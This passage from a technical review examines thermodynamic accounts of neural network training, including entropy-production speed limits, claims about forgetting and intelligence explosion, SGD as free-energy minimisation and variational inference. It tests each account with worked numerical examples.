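Physicists derived this inequality for real particles more than a decade earlier. They started from Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT log 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is temperature. Only an infinitely slow process reaches that minimum. Aurell and colleagues asked how much more heat a process must release if it has to finish on time. They found that the minimum total entropy production is the squared transport distance, weighted by how easily the particle moves, divided by temperature times duration. They illustrated it with a numerical model of a micron-sized particle in laser traps. *Fluctuation Relations in Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2013) presents the result as a finite-time refinement of the second law, in which the process that produces the least entropy follows the shortest path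 between the two distributions.

Seroussi, Alemi and colleagues (2023) applied the limit to neural networks, trained with and without noise, in *Speed Limits for Deep Learning*, which Okanohara does not cite. Without noise, entropy production is the fall in training loss, and for a single network W2 is the straight-line distance between its initial and final weights. The ratio of actual to minimum training time is then t times the fall in loss, divided by the squared distance. For very wide networks that behave almost linearly in their weights, they calculated that the length of the training path is within a constant factor of the straight-line distance, and that training takes longer than the minimum mainly because its speed is uneven. The Gaussian example behaves the same way.

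They also measured this ratio for a small image classifier trained on up to 5,000 images. After a short, inefficient start, in which the loss fell sharply but accuracy hardly changed, the network stayed within a roughly constant factor of the limit. The experiment does not show how close ordinary training comes to the limit, because it used tiny learning rates to imitate continuous training and the best test accuracy was about 47%.

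The bound applies more literally to machines that compute with thermal fluctuations, because their entropy production is real heat. Whitelam (2026), in *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer*, simulated such a machine on a standard classification task and found ways to run it within 40% of the efficiency limit without losing accuracy. His result applies to using a machine that is already trained.

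### When the loss or the temperature changes during training

The inequality Σ ≥ W2²/t holds however we steer the runs, as long as probability flows continuously. The equality between Σ and the fall in F is more fragile, because it needs a fixed objective and a constant temperature. If either changes, the product rule adds two terms:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = -\sigma + \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial t}\right] - \frac{dT}{dt}\,H[q].$$

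If we switch to harder examples halfway through training, the loss of every current configuration may jump, and F then rises although no run has moved. Lowering the temperature T also changes F without any run moving. In the Gaussian example, the entropy after one unit of time is 0.67, so halving T from 0.1 to 0.05 at that moment raises F by 0.033. When T changes, even the change in F depends on the parameter's units. Measuring the parameter in units ten times smaller adds 2.3 to its entropy, and the same halving of T then raises F by 0.148.

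Okanohara acknowledges that learning-rate schedules and changes of batch size alter the effective noise, and presents constant T as an idealisation. His claim that F still decreases steadily when the noise is heavy-tailed, with occasional very large jumps, cannot be true of the same F. For the loss θ²/2, heavy-tailed noise gives the runs a heavy-tailed final distribution, while the minimiser of F is a Gaussian. Runs that started in that Gaussian would move away from it, so F would rise. Whether the noise in real training is close enough to his model is an empirical question.

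These conditions matter most for Okanohara's account of teaching methods. Curriculum learning presents easier material before harder material, and knowledge distillation trains a network to imitate another network's outputs. He suggests that both reduce unnecessary entropy production by steering the runs along smoother paths. But if the loss and temperature are fixed, the entropy production between two distributions is the difference in F between them, and no procedure can reduce it. A curriculum can reduce entropy production only by changing the objective during training, and then the change in F alone no longer gives the total.

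Such savings are possible. Suppose the runs start as a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 0.1, the loss is θ²/2 and T = 0.1. Training on this loss for ten units of time brings the mean to within 0.0001 of zero and produces 2.0 units of entropy. If we instead use the loss (θ − c)²/2 and keep c 0.2 below the mean, the mean moves at a constant speed of 0.2 and reaches zero after ten units of time. This produces 10 × 0.2² = 0.4 units of entropy, the minimum that the speed limit allows.

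This small curriculum cuts entropy production by four fifths and yields the same final models, with the same average loss, in the same training time. Nobody pays for entropy production in this sense, so reducing it has no value unless it brings some other benefit. Okanohara expects excess entropy production to show up as instability, sensitivity to settings and poor reproducibility, but he reports no measurements. He also notes that a path with low entropy production need not lead to a model that generalises well, and that noise can help training escape bad basins.

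He also argues that curricula and distillation add no "epiplexity". Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) coined this term in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* for the amount of structure, as opposed to randomness, that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. But they show that reordering the same data can increase epiplexity, though they caution that more of it does not guarantee success on any particular new task. Reordering can therefore matter for reasons other than a smoother path. A teacher network trained on data the student has not seen also gives the student new information in the ordinary sense.

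### Forgetting and the ability to learn a second task

Neural networks that learn one task after another often lose the ability to do the first, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In the first paper, Okanohara explains that later learning is difficult because training has gathered the runs into a small region, far from most other solutions, and moving to those solutions quickly produces a lot of entropy. He concludes that ensembles with higher entropy are closer to a wider range of future objectives and can adapt to them while producing less entropy.

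The Wasserstein distance does not support this conclusion. Suppose the solutions to a new task form a Gaussian with mean 5 and variance 0.1. W2² is 25 from an ensemble with mean 0 and variance 0.1, and 25.47 from one with mean 0 and variance 1. The more spread-out ensemble is further away because W2 depends on how far every run must move, including those that start farther from the new solutions. A wide ensemble is more likely to already have at least one run near the new solutions, but neither W2 nor F measures that.

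The sequel, Part II, tries to make the loss of adaptability precise. Its subtitle in February 2026 was *Critical Period Closure and Continual Learning Failure*, after the stage in an animal's development when certain abilities must form. The argument in Okanohara's February version follows a run while holding its noise fixed and asks how much the end point moves if we nudge the starting point. If a nudge of 1 shifts the end point by 0.5, training has contracted that direction by half. (For many parameters, the matrix of these responses is the Jacobian.) The paper makes three main claims about it:

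- Contraction accumulates over successive phases of training, so the directions that the network can still use only ever become fewer.
- Forgetting is inevitable once the number of directions that a new task needs exceeds what is left among those that leave the old task's performance unchanged.
- Once a network has to move a distance δ away from the good solutions to the old task, its free energy on that task rises by at least μδ²/2, where μ is the curvature of the loss there.

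The last claim is a standard property of curved basins and is plausible close to a solution. With μ = 1, moving by 0.5 raises the loss by at least 0.125. This describes how much the loss rises once forgetting happens, so the argument depends mainly on the other two claims.

The responses of successive phases multiply, so two phases that each halve a nudge leave a quarter of it. If one phase flattens a direction completely, no later phase can recover where the run started along that direction. But a phase can also amplify a nudge, as happens where the loss curves downwards, and a doubling after a halving brings the response back to 1. In the smooth Langevin model, complete flattening never happens in finite time, because the determinant of the response matrix is an exponential, which is never zero. The paper's introduction allows for recovery through "additional expansion dynamics", but its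 abstract states that the usable capacity can only decrease.

Runs can also remain adaptable when their response is small. With the loss θ²/2, a nudge to the starting point shrinks as e⁻ᵗ, so only 0.005% of it is left after ten units of time. If a new task then moves the best value from 0 to 5, the runs go there exactly as fast as they would have at the start. The small response means only that the starting point no longer matters, which is usually what we want from training.

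The paper links this to thermodynamics by asserting, without deriving it, that excess entropy production contracts the response. The whole explanation depends on this step. Pure diffusion is a counterexample to any general link between dissipation and collapse. If the loss is constant and T = 0.1, the variance of a Gaussian ensemble grows from 1 to 1.2 in one unit of time. This produces 0.0091 units of entropy, but the response to a nudge is still exactly 1.

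Directions that barely affect the old task behave similarly. In a basin with curvature k, the variance of the runs settles at T/k. At T = 0.1, that is 0.1 where the curvature is 1 and 10 where it is 0.01. At constant temperature, the runs therefore end up most spread out along the flat directions, whose disappearance is supposed to cause forgetting. If the runs start with a variance of 1, they spread out along the direction with curvature 0.01 while their response to a nudge slowly shrinks.

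The threshold in the second claim compares two different kinds of quantity. The new task's requirement is a "stable rank", which is 1 if its loss curves in a single direction and 2 if it curves equally in two. The remaining capacity is an average of squared responses, which is 1 if training has contracted nothing. So a task whose loss curves equally in two directions exceeds even a network's full capacity. Suppose the old task depends only on a parameter a, with loss a²/2, and the new one only on b and c, with loss (b² + c²)/2. Training on the old task doesn't change b or c, so the capacity is 1 and the requirement is 2. The theorem then implies that forgetting is inevitable, but the network can learn the new task without changing a.

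In the February paper, the network loses "task-preserving support", a set of directions that remain usable. This support is not the entropy H in F, so we can't infer its loss directly from a fall in F. Okanohara says nobody can observe it directly in large models and suggests stand-ins such as the curvatures of the loss. He describes the assumption of a curved basin as local and the comparison with the freezing of glass as an interpretation, without claiming a real phase transition. The only empirical evidence is one figure comparing noisy training with the optimal path, and Okanohara describes it as schematic in the caption.

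In his September revision, Okanohara withdrew several claims, including the threshold, the rule that capacity can never increase, and the inference from entropy production to forgetting. The revision also adds a pilot experiment on a small regression network, with four checkpoints, six related synthetic tasks and two ways of treating the optimiser's state. The results were unstable, with one reported correlation between 0.65 and 0.92 for four random seeds and −0.67 for the fifth. Okanohara does not claim statistical significance and states that the pilot does not test the revised paper's theorem about the cost of adaptation.

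### Whether the limit rules out an explosion of intelligence

Okanohara writes at the end of the first paper that anyone who predicts instantaneous or arbitrarily explosive growth in intelligence is assuming vanishing entropy production, unlimited time or a failure of the theory's assumptions. He calls this a conceptual implication and gives no concrete bound on any particular system.

The speed limit sets a minimum on entropy production, and a fast change requires a lot of it. Someone who predicts explosive growth should therefore expect entropy production to be very large. That would be an obstacle only if something capped it, and the paper contains no cap. If we multiply both the loss and the temperature by ten in the Gaussian example, the runs go through exactly the same distributions ten times as fast, covering the same distance in 0.1 units of time. F falls by 20.4 instead of 2.04,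 and the minimum rises from 1.88 to 18.8, so the inequality still holds by the same ratio.

Seroussi and colleagues had already pointed this out. In the continuous model, scaling up the loss or the learning rate pushes the minimum training time towards zero. In practice, gradient descent breaks down when its steps become too large, but the speed limit can't be used to predict the step size at which this happens. Under the limit, faster training requires more of a quantity that we can apparently increase as much as we like, so the limit rules out only instantaneous change.

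Distance in parameter space is also a poor measure of intelligence. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with all their connections, can move its weights a long way without changing its predictions. AI developers often make progress by building a larger or different kind of network, but W2 compares distributions over the same parameters, so it does not define a distance between a small network and a large one.

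A limit on physical energy would have more force, but the known one is far beyond the reach of current hardware. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, calculate that Landauer's principle allows a learner at room temperature to acquire at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits of structure per joule. This limit applies to a learner that reuses its memory and spends energy resetting it. A learner that is given blank memory, and so spends no energy on resetting, can copy information about its environment while releasing arbitrarily little heat.

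## Whether stochastic gradient descent minimises a free energy in practice

Okanohara's model adds equally strong noise to every parameter. In ordinary training, the noise arises because stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a mini-batch of a few randomly chosen training examples. If this noise were equally strong in every direction, SGD would approximately minimise F for the training loss. In neural networks the noise is very uneven, so SGD instead minimises a free energy built on a different function, which nobody can write down for a realistic network. In experiments from 2025, loss and entropy both rose with the learning rate, roughly as they would if SGD minimised a free energy, but SGD could produce the same pattern without minimising F.

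### Why mini-batch noise suggests a temperature

An SGD step is θ ← θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate and g is the average gradient of B randomly chosen examples. Suppose that, along one parameter, the gradients of single examples have variance c. The average of B of them has variance c/B, so each step adds a random displacement with variance η²c/B. A Langevin step of size η would add a variance of 2Tη. The two match when

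$$T = \frac{\eta c}{2B}.$$

With c = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128, the temperature T is about 0.0004. T is proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the batch size, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, use this to explain why networks trained with larger batches generalise well if the learning rate grows in proportion.

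At a fixed learning rate, the noise keeps the weights moving around a minimum. In most of the work below, q is the distribution of weights that a single run visits over a long time. This matches the spread across runs only if every run eventually covers the same region.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out this distribution near a minimum. They assumed that the noise is Gaussian and has the same strength everywhere, that the steps are small enough to treat training as continuous, and that the loss is quadratic. Under these assumptions the distribution is Gaussian. For one parameter with curvature k, its variance is ηc/(2Bk), which equals T/k, the same as in the Gibbs distribution.

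They wanted to use SGD as a Bayesian method that needs little compute. When Φ is the average loss over N examples, the Bayesian posterior is the Gibbs distribution at T = 1/N, so with one parameter the right learning rate is 2B/(Nc). For 50,000 examples, a batch of 128 and c = 1, that is about 0.005. In a test using linear regression on a wine-quality dataset, the measured spread of the weights closely matched the prediction. They also found that momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, changes the size of the spread but not its shape. Carrying over 90% of each step multiplies the temperature by ten.

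### Uneven noise changes what SGD minimises

With many parameters, c usually differs between directions, and then there is no single temperature. For example, the loss 50x² + ½y² has curvature 100 along x and 1 along y. Suppose the gradient variance is also 100 times larger along x, since gradient variance matches curvature near the true parameters of a correctly specified statistical model. The variance of the SGD iterates, ηc/(2Bk), is then the same in both directions. The Gibbs distribution for this loss would be ten times as wide along y as along x, so SGD does not minimise F here. It behaves as if the loss were a constant multiple of x² + y².

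Chaudhari and Soatto generalise this. They take the long-run distribution of SGD, q_ss, and define an effective potential as −T log q_ss, with T = η/(2B). The free energy, which is the average of this potential minus T times the entropy, never rises during training, and q_ss minimises it. Any distribution minimises the free energy built on −T times its own logarithm, so the result is informative only with their further claim that the potential depends only on the architecture and the data, and is therefore the same for every learning rate and batch size. They derive this claim by assuming that the part of the gradient that the potential does not explain has zero divergence. They also prove that the potential equals the training loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction.

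The gradient noise is not equal in all directions. Chaudhari and Soatto measured its covariance matrix in small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR. The matrix's rank was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights, so nearly all directions had practically no noise.

Uneven noise can also make the weights move in loops. If the noise pushes mainly along the diagonal x = y and the loss is steeper along x, weights pushed to (1, 1) lose their x displacement first and return to the minimum at (0, 0) by way of (0, 1). Weights pushed to (−1, −1) return by way of (0, −1). Both paths run anticlockwise, so the weights circulate on average. Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network for 100,000 epochs (passes through the data) and found slow periodic components in its weights' movement, which purely random jitter would not produce.

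These loops also break the link between F and entropy production. Probability keeps flowing after the histogram stops changing, so the squared speed of the flow keeps adding up while F stays the same. Okanohara's equality between the two therefore requires even noise as well as a fixed loss and temperature.

### Reading the temperature off a trained network

Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, tested whether SGD minimises a free energy defined with the ordinary training loss. They checked whether any temperature fits SGD's behaviour, rather than calculating one from the learning rate and batch size.

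They trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. The 8-channel version was underparameterised, meaning that it could not fit every training image, while the 64-channel version was overparameterised and could. Both used normalisation layers, which make the network's output independent of the length of its weight vector. The length still affects how far each step turns the weights, so they rescaled the weight vector to length 1 after every step. They used plain SGD with a batch size of 128 for 1.6 million steps, at 28 learning rates from 0.00001 to 1.

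The average loss was easy to measure. To estimate the entropy, they took 1,000 weight vectors from a stretch of the run, linked each to its 50 nearest neighbours and added up the lengths of the links. Up to a constant, the estimate is the number of parameters times the logarithm of this total length. For each learning rate, they then looked for a temperature T at which that learning rate gave a lower value of U − TS than every other, where U is the average loss and S is the entropy. This amounts to measuring the slope dU/dS.

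In the 8-channel network, loss and entropy both settled at levels that rose with the learning rate, and the fitted temperature rose smoothly between learning rates of about 0.0002 and 0.01. The researchers left out smaller learning rates, at which the runs had not settled, and larger ones, at which the weights moved almost randomly over the sphere. The 64-channel network behaved similarly between 0.001 and about 0.005, but at lower learning rates its loss and entropy kept falling. At those lower rates, the ratio of the change in loss to the change in entropy shrank towards zero during training. The researchers found the same two patterns in ResNet-18, a larger convolutional design, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

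In runs that have not settled, the ratio does not measure noise strength, as a temperature would. In the earlier Gaussian example, the same ratio is 2.8 over the first unit of time, although T is 0.1. The gradients give better evidence that noise stops mattering in large networks.

### Why the noise can vanish in large networks

Suppose two training examples have losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)². Their average is smallest at w = 0, where the two gradients are −1 and +1. These cancel on average, but SGD with a batch size of one uses only one of them at each step, so it never settles at the minimum. If the losses are instead ½w² and 2w², the gradients w and 4w both vanish at w = 0. The gradient noise then shrinks in proportion to the average gradient as w approaches 0, so SGD with a small learning rate can converge exactly.

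Sadrtdinov and colleagues measure this with a signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the average gradient divided by the typical deviation of a single gradient from that average. In the underparameterised example the ratio is |w|, which goes to zero at the minimum. In the overparameterised example it is 2.5|w| / 1.5|w|, or about 1.7 for any nonzero w.

They confirmed the account in a toy model on an ordinary sphere, where each example has zero loss along one great circle. Two great circles always cross, so a model with two examples can fit both, and SGD with a small learning rate reduced the loss to 10⁻¹⁶. Three great circles generally have no common point, and SGD kept fluctuating with three examples.

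The real 64-channel network fit the account less well. Its signal-to-noise ratio kept falling when it should have settled at a constant. When the full gradient shrank by a factor of 100, the gradients that SGD used shrank by a factor of only about 36. With fewer training images, the two shrank at closer to the same rate. Sadrtdinov and colleagues conclude that the network was probably not overparameterised enough, and that confirming this would take an impractically long run. Noise might therefore eventually stop its progress. They also note that large foundation models are typically underparameterised because their datasets are so big, so the smoothly rising temperature is probably more relevant to them.

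### How much the fitted temperature proves

The evidence is that some temperature puts the minimum in the right place, and that this temperature rises with the learning rate. The researchers chose each temperature to put the minimum there, so its position alone is not evidence. Such a temperature might not have existed. Suppose three learning rates give average losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. If the entropies are 0, 10 and 18, the middle learning rate has the lowest free energy at any temperature between 0.01 and 0.025. If they are 0, 10 and 40, it never does, because it beats the lowest rate only above 0.01 and the highest only below 0.0067. So the test is whether loss curves upwards when we plot it against entropy.

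SGD would pass this test in any quadratic basin, however uneven its noise. Under Mandt and colleagues' formula, doubling the learning rate doubles the variance in every direction. This doubles the average excess loss and raises the entropy by a fixed amount, so loss curves upwards as a function of entropy and the fitted temperature is proportional to the learning rate. In the example with curvatures of 100 and 1, where SGD has the same variance s in both directions, the fitted temperature is 50.5s. The Gibbs distribution at that temperature has the same average loss but 1.62 more units of entropy. SGD therefore passes the test at every learning rate without minimising F, because the test compares SGD's distributions only with one another and the true minimiser need not be among them.

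The entropy estimate is also weak. Its unknown constant is harmless because only differences in entropy matter, but 1,000 points in a space with many thousands of dimensions mostly show the size of the cloud of weights and very little of its shape. Suppose the weights move in only 1% of the directions, as Chaudhari and Soatto's noise measurements suggest they might, and the cloud doubles in size along those directions. The true entropy rises by 1% of D log 2, where D is the number of parameters, but the estimate rises by nearly D log 2, so the fitted temperature would be about 100 times too low. The fitted temperature could still rise with the learning rate, so I would trust the direction of the trend but not the values.

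Sadrtdinov and colleagues also left out most of what practitioners vary. They kept the batch size fixed, so they did not test whether the temperature falls as batches grow. They did not use momentum or Adam, whose variants are the most common optimisers for large models.

### Weight decay as pressure

*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues, November 2025), from the same group, extends the analogy to weights that can change length. The output of a scale-invariant network does not depend on the length of its weight vector, so the gradient is always perpendicular to the vector and each gradient step makes it slightly longer. Weight decay shortens it, and the length settles where the two effects balance.

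The researchers treat the weight decay coefficient λ as pressure p and half the squared length of the weight vector as volume V. With a suitable temperature T, these obey the ideal gas law pV = RT, where R is (d − 1)/2 and d is the number of parameters. SGD should then minimise the Gibbs energy, U − TS + pV. At a fixed learning rate η, the length is proportional to the fourth root of η/λ and the temperature to the square root of ηλ. Making the weight decay 16 times stronger halves the length and quadruples the temperature. The temperature rises because SGD turns a short weight vector further at each step than a long one.

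For real networks, the energy U is the effective potential of Chaudhari and Soatto rather than the training loss. Because this potential is unknown, the researchers could not check directly whether SGD minimises the Gibbs energy. They checked it only in a simulation with three parameters and even noise, where the observed states were at or very near the minimum among the settings they tried.

For networks they tested a predicted relation between entropies instead:

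$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \log\eta} - \frac{\partial S}{\partial \log\lambda} = \frac{d-1}{2}.$$

A thin ResNet-18 with 43,692 parameters was trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The right-hand side is then about 21,846. After the noisy entropy estimates were smoothed, the left-hand side agreed with this value to within about 3%.

This precise match does not show that SGD minimises a free energy, because the relation holds for any distribution of weight directions that depends only on the product ηλ, provided that the length of the weights follows the predicted law. The entropy of the weights is the entropy of their direction plus (d − 1) times the logarithm of their length. The direction contributes equally to the two derivatives, so it cancels from their difference. The length contributes (d − 1)/4 to the first derivative and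 −(d − 1)/4 to the second, which makes the difference (d − 1)/2. Errors in the entropy estimate also largely cancel, because stretching the whole cloud of weights changes the estimate by nearly the right amount whatever the cloud's shape.

Contrary to the simple picture, the strength of the noise in the experiment changed with the settings. At the strongest weight decay, 0.1, the temperature fell as the learning rate rose from 0.1 to about 0.3.

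### Forces that come from finite steps

Noise can steer training in ways that the entropy H does not capture. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) showed in *Neural Thermodynamics* that SGD with a finite learning rate η approximately follows the gradient of the loss plus weight decay plus η/4 times the average squared size of the mini-batch gradients. They call this last term an effective entropy and its gradient an entropic force. But training lowers this "entropy", and it does not measure how spread out the weights are.

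The force is easiest to follow in a model that multiplies its input by two weights, u and w. The prediction depends only on the product uw, so the pairs (4, 1) and (2, 2) are equivalent. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to the product, one step changes u by −ηgw and w by −ηgu, and a little algebra shows that

$$u^2 - w^2 \;\to\; (u^2 - w^2)(1 - \eta^2 g^2).$$

With ηg = 0.1, each step removes 1% of the imbalance, so half of it is gone after about 69 steps. With infinitely small steps, the imbalance would never change. As long as mini-batches keep g away from zero, SGD gradually moves the weights towards equal size.

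This contradicts F as a description of training. Networks with rectified linear units can increase the weights in one layer and decrease them in another in the same way. In Okanohara's model, the noise spreads the runs along such directions indefinitely, whereas SGD brings them to a balanced point.

Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer network of this kind and found that its gradients became more balanced as the extra term fell, but their balance showed no such relation to the training loss. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the gradients grew when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, as we would expect if a lower rate penalises them less. Ziyin and colleagues also proved that the extra term selects solutions in which any two deep linear networks trained on the same task have matching hidden layers, apart from rotation and scale. Two vision models pretrained on ImageNet showed a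 weaker version of this alignment.

Their results on flatness count against the idea that training noise always favours wide basins. In two-layer linear networks, SGD finds the flattest solution if the label noise is equally large for every output, but it can settle on arbitrarily sharp solutions if the noise is uneven. The theory covers only the leading effect of the learning rate, and in one experiment it failed to explain the last phase of training, when sharpness and the extra term rose together.

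### A language model trained with Adam

*Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss of a language model as a steep valley with a river along the bottom. Training moves the weights slowly along the river while noise pushes them back and forth across the valley. For SGD, this noise adds ησ²/4 to the average loss in each steep direction, where η is the learning rate and σ² is the variance of the mini-batch gradient. The added loss doesn't depend on the curvature because the weights spread out less where the valley is steeper, which physicists call equipartition.

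Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter, can be approximated by a simplified version that keeps only the sign of each gradient. The loss added by gradient noise is then proportional to ησ instead of ησ², where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Since σ falls with the square root of the batch size B, making the batch four times as large halves the added loss, while under SGD it would reduce the added loss to a quarter. An optimiser's effective temperature therefore depends on its update rule, and the formula η/B applies only to SGD.

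They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 10,000 steps with Adam, lowering the learning rate to various final values over the last 1,000 steps. Except at the smallest final learning rates η, the validation loss was close to 3.145 + 110η, so raising η by 0.0001 increased the loss by about 0.011. From this slope they estimated that the loss is steep in only about 5 million directions, or 4% of the number of parameters. The loss was lowest at η of about 0.00005 and rose again below that, which they attributed to lowering the learning rate too fast for the weights to settle.

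In this picture, an entropic force also pushes the weights towards wider parts of the valley. To look for it, Liu and colleagues compared runs with main learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012 and the same final rate. Without the force, the loss should depend only on the sum of the learning rates over all steps. They found that the three curves nearly coincided, so the force was close to zero, but noted that it may grow later in training. They did not measure the entropy of the weights, and noise can make the loss rise linearly with the learning rate whether or not the optimiser minimises a free energy.

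## Variational inference: the distribution as a belief about parameters

Variational inference minimises a free energy by design. The distribution q describes a belief about the parameters, and Bayes' rule determines which free energy to minimise and fixes its temperature at 1. In practice, Bayesian neural networks often predict better at lower temperatures. The best current explanation is that cooling makes up for several separate errors, some in the models and some in the approximations.

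### From Bayes' rule to a free energy

Bayes' rule turns a prior belief π(θ) into a posterior belief, which takes the data D into account:

$$p(\theta\mid D) = \frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)}{p(D)}.$$

The likelihood p(D|θ) is the probability that configuration θ gives to the observed data. The evidence p(D), or marginal likelihood, is the average of the likelihood over the prior. It is the normalising constant of the Gibbs distribution with a prior, and we usually can't compute it for a neural network.

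To get around this, solve Bayes' rule for the evidence and take the negative logarithm:

$$-\log p(D) = -\log p(D\mid\theta) - \log\pi(\theta) + \log p(\theta\mid D).$$

The left-hand side does not depend on θ, so it stays the same if we average the right-hand side over any distribution q. Adding and subtracting the average of log q then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[-\log p(D\mid\theta)] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) = -\log p(D) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta\mid D)\big).$$

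The left-hand side is the variational free energy, which we can estimate without knowing the evidence. As in the earlier proof for the Gibbs distribution, only the KL divergence on the right depends on q, so the posterior minimises the free energy, and the minimum is the negative log evidence. The negative of the variational free energy therefore never exceeds log p(D), so it is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

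This is the earlier free energy with a prior. Bayes' rule fixes T at 1 if Φ is the negative log-likelihood summed over all the data, and at 1/n if Φ is the average over n examples. Using the average loss with T = 1 would give 50,000 images the weight of a single observation.

Suppose we measure an unknown quantity θ ten times, each time with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the measurements average 1. Our prior is N(0, 1). The prior and each measurement contribute a precision (inverse variance) of 1, and precisions add, so the posterior has a precision of 11 and a variance of 1/11 ≈ 0.091. Its mean is 10/11 ≈ 0.909, because the prior pulls the estimate slightly towards 0. If we centred q on 1 instead and kept the variance, the variational free energy would be 0.045 higher.

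### How the evidence penalises needless complexity

The minimum of the variational free energy is useful for comparing models. The table compares three models of the ten measurements, identical except for their priors. The misfit is the average negative log-likelihood under each model's posterior, minus the lowest value any θ can achieve.

| Prior on θ | Average misfit | KL divergence from prior | Total |
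|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| N(0, 1) | 0.50 | 1.16 | 1.65 |
| N(0, 100) | 0.50 | 2.96 | 3.46 |

The total is the negative log evidence, up to a constant that all three models share. The first model is too rigid to fit the data. The third fits as well as the second, but its prior puts most of its probability on values such as −8 and 15, which are inconsistent with the data. The evidence for the second model, N(0, 1), is about 28 times that for the rigid model and 6 times that for the broad one.

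A model therefore pays for flexibility that the data do not use. But the N(0, 1) and N(0, 100) models have posterior means of 0.909 and 0.999 and almost the same variance, so they make similar predictions. The factor of 6 compares the priors more than the trained models, and high evidence is not the same as low error on new data. (PAC-Bayes theory gives the KL term a separate justification, as a limit on overfitting.)

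The statistician Sumio Watanabe showed that, for large datasets, the negative log evidence is approximately nL + λ log n, where L is the average loss of the best configuration and λ is a number called the learning coefficient. In ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters. In our example it is ½, so the penalty λ log n is 1.15 for ten measurements and 3.45 for a thousand. The exact values are 1.65 and 3.95 (if the measurements still average 1), so the error does not grow with n. When many configurations make the same predictions, λ can be less than half the number of parameters. For example, if a model's output is the product uw of two weights and the true value is 0, λ is still ½ despite the extra parameter. A neural network with a billion weights can therefore have a penalty much smaller than half a billion times log n.

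### Minimising it step by step

To apply this to a network, we first choose a family of distributions that we can describe with a manageable list of numbers. The most common choice, the mean-field Gaussian, gives each weight an independent Gaussian with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, which doubles the number of quantities to learn.

At each training step, we draw a random number ε from N(0, 1) for each weight and set θ = μ + σε. We compute the gradient g of the loss at θ as in ordinary training, using a mini-batch and scaling the result up to the whole dataset. By the chain rule, the gradient for μ is g and the gradient for σ is gε. We add the gradients of the KL term, which have a simple formula for Gaussians, and update μ and σ by gradient descent. The 2015 method *Bayes by Backprop* works this way.

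In the measurement example, suppose we start at the prior, with μ = 0 and σ = 1, and draw ε = 0.5. Then θ = 0.5 and g = 10 × (0.5 − 1) = −5. The KL term's gradient is zero at the prior, so the gradient is −5 for μ and −2.5 for σ. With a learning rate of 0.01, μ rises to 0.05 and σ to 1.025. The exact gradients, averaged over all draws, are −10 and +10, so this step widened q when it should have narrowed it. Gradients from single draws are noisy and often have this kind of error, but the errors average out over many small steps, and μ and σ² settle near 0.909 and 0.091.

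### What a restricted family loses

In this example the posterior is a Gaussian over one parameter, so the family contains it. A network's posterior is usually far more complicated, and then the method finds the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior.

A mean-field family can't represent correlations between parameters. Suppose a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and the two inputs are always equal in the training data. The data constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference. If each weight has the prior N(0, 1), the exact posterior might have a variance of 1/21 ≈ 0.048 along the direction of the sum and 1 along the direction of the difference. The best mean-field Gaussian has a variance of 1/11 ≈ 0.091 in both directions, because its precision is the average of the exact posterior's two precisions, 21 and 1.

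So the approximation is far too confident about the difference and not confident enough about the sum. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that, in Bayesian linear regression, mean-field predictions averaged over the training inputs are at least as uncertain as the exact ones whenever the prior has the same variance for every weight. Mean-field inference is overconfident about the weights and on unfamiliar inputs, as practitioners usually describe it, but underconfident on inputs like the training data.

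The error grows with the number of parameters. If the model has 1,024 inputs that are always equal, and the data again cut the variance along their common direction to 0.048, the mean-field variance is 0.98. The prior variance was 1, so the approximation keeps almost all of the prior's uncertainty along the one direction that the data determined.

A single Gaussian also can't represent multiple peaks, or modes. Suppose the posterior has two equal peaks of variance 1, at −5 and 5. A Gaussian that covers one peak has a KL divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.69 from the posterior. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the posterior has a divergence of about 3.7, because it puts a lot of probability between the peaks, where the posterior has very little. Variational inference therefore tends to fit one peak and miss the other.

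Real networks have posteriors with complicated shapes. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method whose samples come from the true posterior if it runs for long enough. In a plot of the plane through three samples from one run on CIFAR-10, the samples appeared to lie in three separate modes. In the paper's comparison, deep ensembles, which simply average the predictions of separately trained networks, came closer to HMC's predictions than mean-field inference did.

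### The cold posterior effect

If the model is right and the computation is exact, T = 1 gives the best predictions on average. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) reported that T = 1 did badly in practice. Lower temperatures did better, and they called this the cold posterior effect.

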